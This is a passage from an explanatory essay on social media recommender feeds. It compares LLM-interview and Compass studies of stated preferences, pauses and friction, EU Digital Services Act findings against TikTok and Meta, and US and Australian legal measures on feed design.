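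People answer a language model's questions about what the feed is for, which topics belong in it, and what tone and qualities the posts should have. After each answer, they mark how important that preference is. The system writes a detailed description from the conversation, discards irrelevant posts and scores the rest against the description, without using likes or viewing time.

The researchers tested this on 400 Americans, using a fixed collection of 20,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Everyone first described a feed without help. The researchers then randomly assigned people either to the interview or to written instructions on similar topics, and each person gave a second description. Participants then saw the top 20 posts from both their feeds, in random order, and said which feed they preferred.

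| How people made their second feed | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written instructions | 33% | 37% | 28% |

People who had the interview liked 56% of the posts in their second feed, compared with 50% in their first, and the share they disliked fell from 28% to 22%. Written instructions made no significant difference. This suggests that the interview's questions helped, and that the improvement didn't come only from having a second try.

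The 48% comes from participants comparing the interview feed with one they had described themselves, not with the feed on X or TikTok. It shows that helping people think produces a better description, but it can't show that they would give up an engagement-based feed for the interview feed.

The interview also seems to have changed people's standards. People who had been interviewed gave lower ratings even to posts in their first feed, perhaps because they now had a clearer idea of what they wanted. This complicates premise 2, because if reflection makes people more demanding, it partly creates the preferences it is supposed to uncover.

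Some of the 29% who preferred their first feed found the interview feed repetitive, even though it was based on preferences they had stated. Another participant, who wanted Star Wars posts, got fewer of them after the interview because the extra preferences diluted the main one.

### Reflection while watching

Compass, a browser extension that Barua and colleagues built for YouTube Shorts, asks people what they want while they watch. If someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, Compass might suggest a preference to avoid video games. It also asks whether particular videos fit a preference, and occasionally summarises what the person has been watching.

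When fewer than 6% of the videos over 48 hours match something a person wants more of, Compass searches YouTube for suitable videos in a background tab, then plays and likes them to change the recommendations. If that doesn't work, it inserts videos directly into the feed. It also removes videos the person wants to avoid. The extension gets a considered preference into the recommender by faking the quick reactions that the recommender learns from, which illustrates premise 1.

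Barua and colleagues gave Compass to eight people and a simpler version to seven others, for up to five half-hour sessions over 10 days. In the simpler version, people could write the same kinds of preference on a separate page. It adjusted the feed once for each new request to see more of something, and people had to press a button to adjust it again.

| Average per person | Compass | Simpler version |
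|---|---|---|
| Changes made to existing preferences | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Share of videos matching what they wanted more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of viewing time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |

All three differences were statistically significant. Compass users also felt more in control of their feeds, and the variety of their videos didn't detectably fall. They rated their time as better spent, but that difference could easily be due to chance in such a small study.

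With Compass, the videos that matched what people said they wanted took up a larger share of viewing time than of the feed, so people appear to have watched them for longer than the other videos. This is some evidence against the view that stated preferences are only aspirations, although people may have watched more patiently because they knew researchers were studying them.

The participants came from a university and were mostly young, and the researchers assigned them alternately instead of at random. The gap in matching videos also narrowed by about 6 percentage points a session, so a longer study might have found a smaller gap. Because the researchers set the length of the sessions, the study can't show whether Compass helps anyone stop watching.

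Participants used Compass mainly to ask for topics, such as the history of the Beatles or restaurants in New York. They rarely asked for more variety, a slower pace or help with compulsive viewing. They made many requests in response to something on the screen, which limits how much this approach can help someone like Hanna, whose feed never shows her the subjects she might come to like.

### Whether low use of controls means that people are content

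Barua and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people seldom use controls such as "not interested" buttons, and that only a small fraction build their own feed on platforms that allow it. People seem more willing to use a feed that someone else has made. Popowski and colleagues note that Bluesky users can choose from tens of thousands of custom feeds, some of which have tens of thousands of users.

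A sceptic can treat people's unchanged settings as revealed preference. On this view, people who really wanted a different feed would take a minute to change the settings, so those who don't must be fairly happy with what they have.

The seven people who used the simpler version of Compass created about as many preferences as the Compass users, so they did want to change their feeds. Yet between them they revised a preference only once, and they pressed the button to adjust the feed fewer than two times each on average. One forgot that the tool existed and described it as "out of sight, out of mind". Their feeds matched their stated wishes much less well, so contentment is unlikely to explain why they did so little.

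Allcott and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion, since most people kept their time limits after a survey guided them through the setup. But researchers recruited and paid the participants in both studies. If an app prompted everyone this way, people would probably use its controls more, and whoever wrote the prompts would gain some influence over what people decided they wanted.

People may also give up on controls that don't seem to work. European Commission officials say that tapping "not interested" on TikTok stops having an effect after a while, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. Kaplan and colleagues found a strong effect when their test accounts pressed the button on cooking videos, so it can work for some topics, at least for a time. A viewer who presses it once or twice and sees a similar video an hour later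 can't tell whether it is working.

### Pauses that people can tap away

Friction means adding a small obstacle, such as a pause or an extra click, so that people notice what they are doing. The break in Kleinberg and colleagues' model is an example. Suppose a viewer has already had enough, but each new video has an 80% chance of getting them to watch it. That viewer watches another 4 videos on average. If the app pauses after the third of these and the viewer always leaves then, the average falls to 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³, or about 2.

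However, if people dismiss a pause as readily as they move to the next video, it has no effect and the average stays at 4. The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment were harder to escape because most people couldn't immediately override them. Friction addresses the part of premise 5 about stopping, but the system still chooses the videos.

### What European regulators have found so far

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take effective steps against them. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that these duties come from Articles 34 and 35 and cover recommender systems.

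When the Commission suspects a breach, it can publish preliminary findings. The company can then examine the evidence and reply. After that, the Commission can issue a decision and a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide turnover. The table lists the Commission's three sets of findings on feed design alongside other recent legal measures.

| Measure | Stage | Premise it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
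| TikTok's addictive design, February 2026 | Preliminary finding | 5: the system takes over selections |
| Facebook's and Instagram's addictive design, July 2026 | Preliminary finding | 5 |
| TikTok's rabbit holes, November 2026 | Preliminary finding | 1 and 3: learning from quick reactions, and amplifying them |
| European KIDS Act | Proposal | 1 |
| Los Angeles case against Meta and YouTube | Jury verdict | 5 |
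| Australia's choice of default feed | Law passed, with detailed rules to come | 5 |

The February case concerns infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constant new content shifts users' brains into "autopilot mode". The Commission also thinks TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

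It wants TikTok to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks, including at night, and change its recommender. It considers the existing screen-time tools too easy to dismiss, a weakness of any pause that users can skip. TikTok called the assessment completely false, according to Particle.news' *EU Finds TikTok’s Addictive Design Likely Breaches Digital Services Act*.

In July the Commission made a similar case against Meta. This finding is also preliminary, although the headline of Moon's (2026) report, *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal*, makes it sound final.

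In the November case, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a system that recommends more of whatever a person interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Investigators examined about 20,000 videos, and Martin reports that they chose ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Officials argued that such videos can look harmless individually but do damage through repetition.

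The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly say they want and to stop using viewing time as a signal, according to Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026). It also wants controls that are easier to find and regular tests of the algorithm. A TikTok spokesperson called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and said users already have direct control over what they see.

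The description of the feed matches independent tests, in which TikTok quickly gave accounts more of what they watched. Outsiders will find the rest harder to check, because the Commission is keeping its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. Whether repetition harms mental health is also a separate question from whether it displaces people's choices.

TikTok says it avoids showing similar videos in a row on themes that could become harmful through repetition, a technique it calls dispersion. Isola points out that TikTok supports its risk rating partly by counting the rule-breaking videos it removed. But dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so those counts don't measure whether someone still sees several sad videos in a row.

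Better evidence may exist. Martin mentions a Bloomberg report on an internal TikTok review. According to the review, the company made changes meant to prevent repeated exposure but withheld them from a control group of about 10% of its users. Comparing that group with other users would show how much the changes reduced repetition.

If TikTok stopped using viewing time, it would lose the signal that people give with the least thought, but it would still have likes, shares and comments. These can mislead too, as replies on X seem to. TikTok would also have much less information about people who watch without pressing anything, unless it asked them.

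The proposed KIDS Act would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement when recommending content to children. Because of the word "solely", a feed that gave a small weight to predicted survey answers might already comply, even if it predicted those answers almost entirely from engagement.

### An American verdict and an Australian law

American courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found against Meta and YouTube in a case brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Because the jury heard both sides, its verdict is closer to final than a preliminary finding, but a judge can set it aside and an appeal court can overturn it. The verdict doesn't specify how either company must rank videos. Settlements can include product changes, although Commission officials told reporters that TikTok's recent settlement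 in Alabama doesn't address the recommender as deeply as their own case does.

On 25 November 2026, Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law, which gives users a right to control their default social feed (GeekRadar, *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands*, 2026). The government plans a 12-month transition for the law as a whole, and the minister still has to make the detailed rules on feeds. The maximum penalty for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The opposition argued that such penalties could lead platforms to restrict lawful speech.

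The Prime Minister of Australia's *My feed, My Way* (2026) sets out a plan for platforms to notify new and existing users that they can choose what their default feed contains. Under the plan, people over 16 can keep personalised recommendations or see only the friends and creators they follow. This choice is supposed to last, whereas many apps that already have a separate tab for followed accounts can return people to the recommended feed on their next visit.

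A notification addresses one reason for low take-up of controls, which is that people forget about them or never find them. The feed people get if they dismiss the notification also matters a great deal. Pearlman (2026), in *Australia unveils landmark Bill to let social media users opt out*, reports that most experts would have preferred an opt-in system, in which people who did nothing would go without the algorithmic feed instead of keeping it. But a low rate of opting in under that system would be no better evidence of considered choice than a low rate of opting out under this one.

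A feed of followed accounts isn't necessarily what people want on reflection either. Participants in Milli and colleagues' study slightly preferred Twitter's ranked tweets to the chronological ones. GeekRadar also notes that the Australian choice determines whose posts appear but not their order, so a platform could still rank posts from followed accounts by how likely they are to get a reaction.

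Platforms could learn a lot from the change if they sent the notification to two randomly chosen groups a few months apart. Researchers could then see how many people switch and how many switch back, and ask both groups which posts they were glad to have seen. Varying the wording and the order of the two options would also help. If those details changed many people's choices, the choices would reflect the notification more than what people want from a feed.
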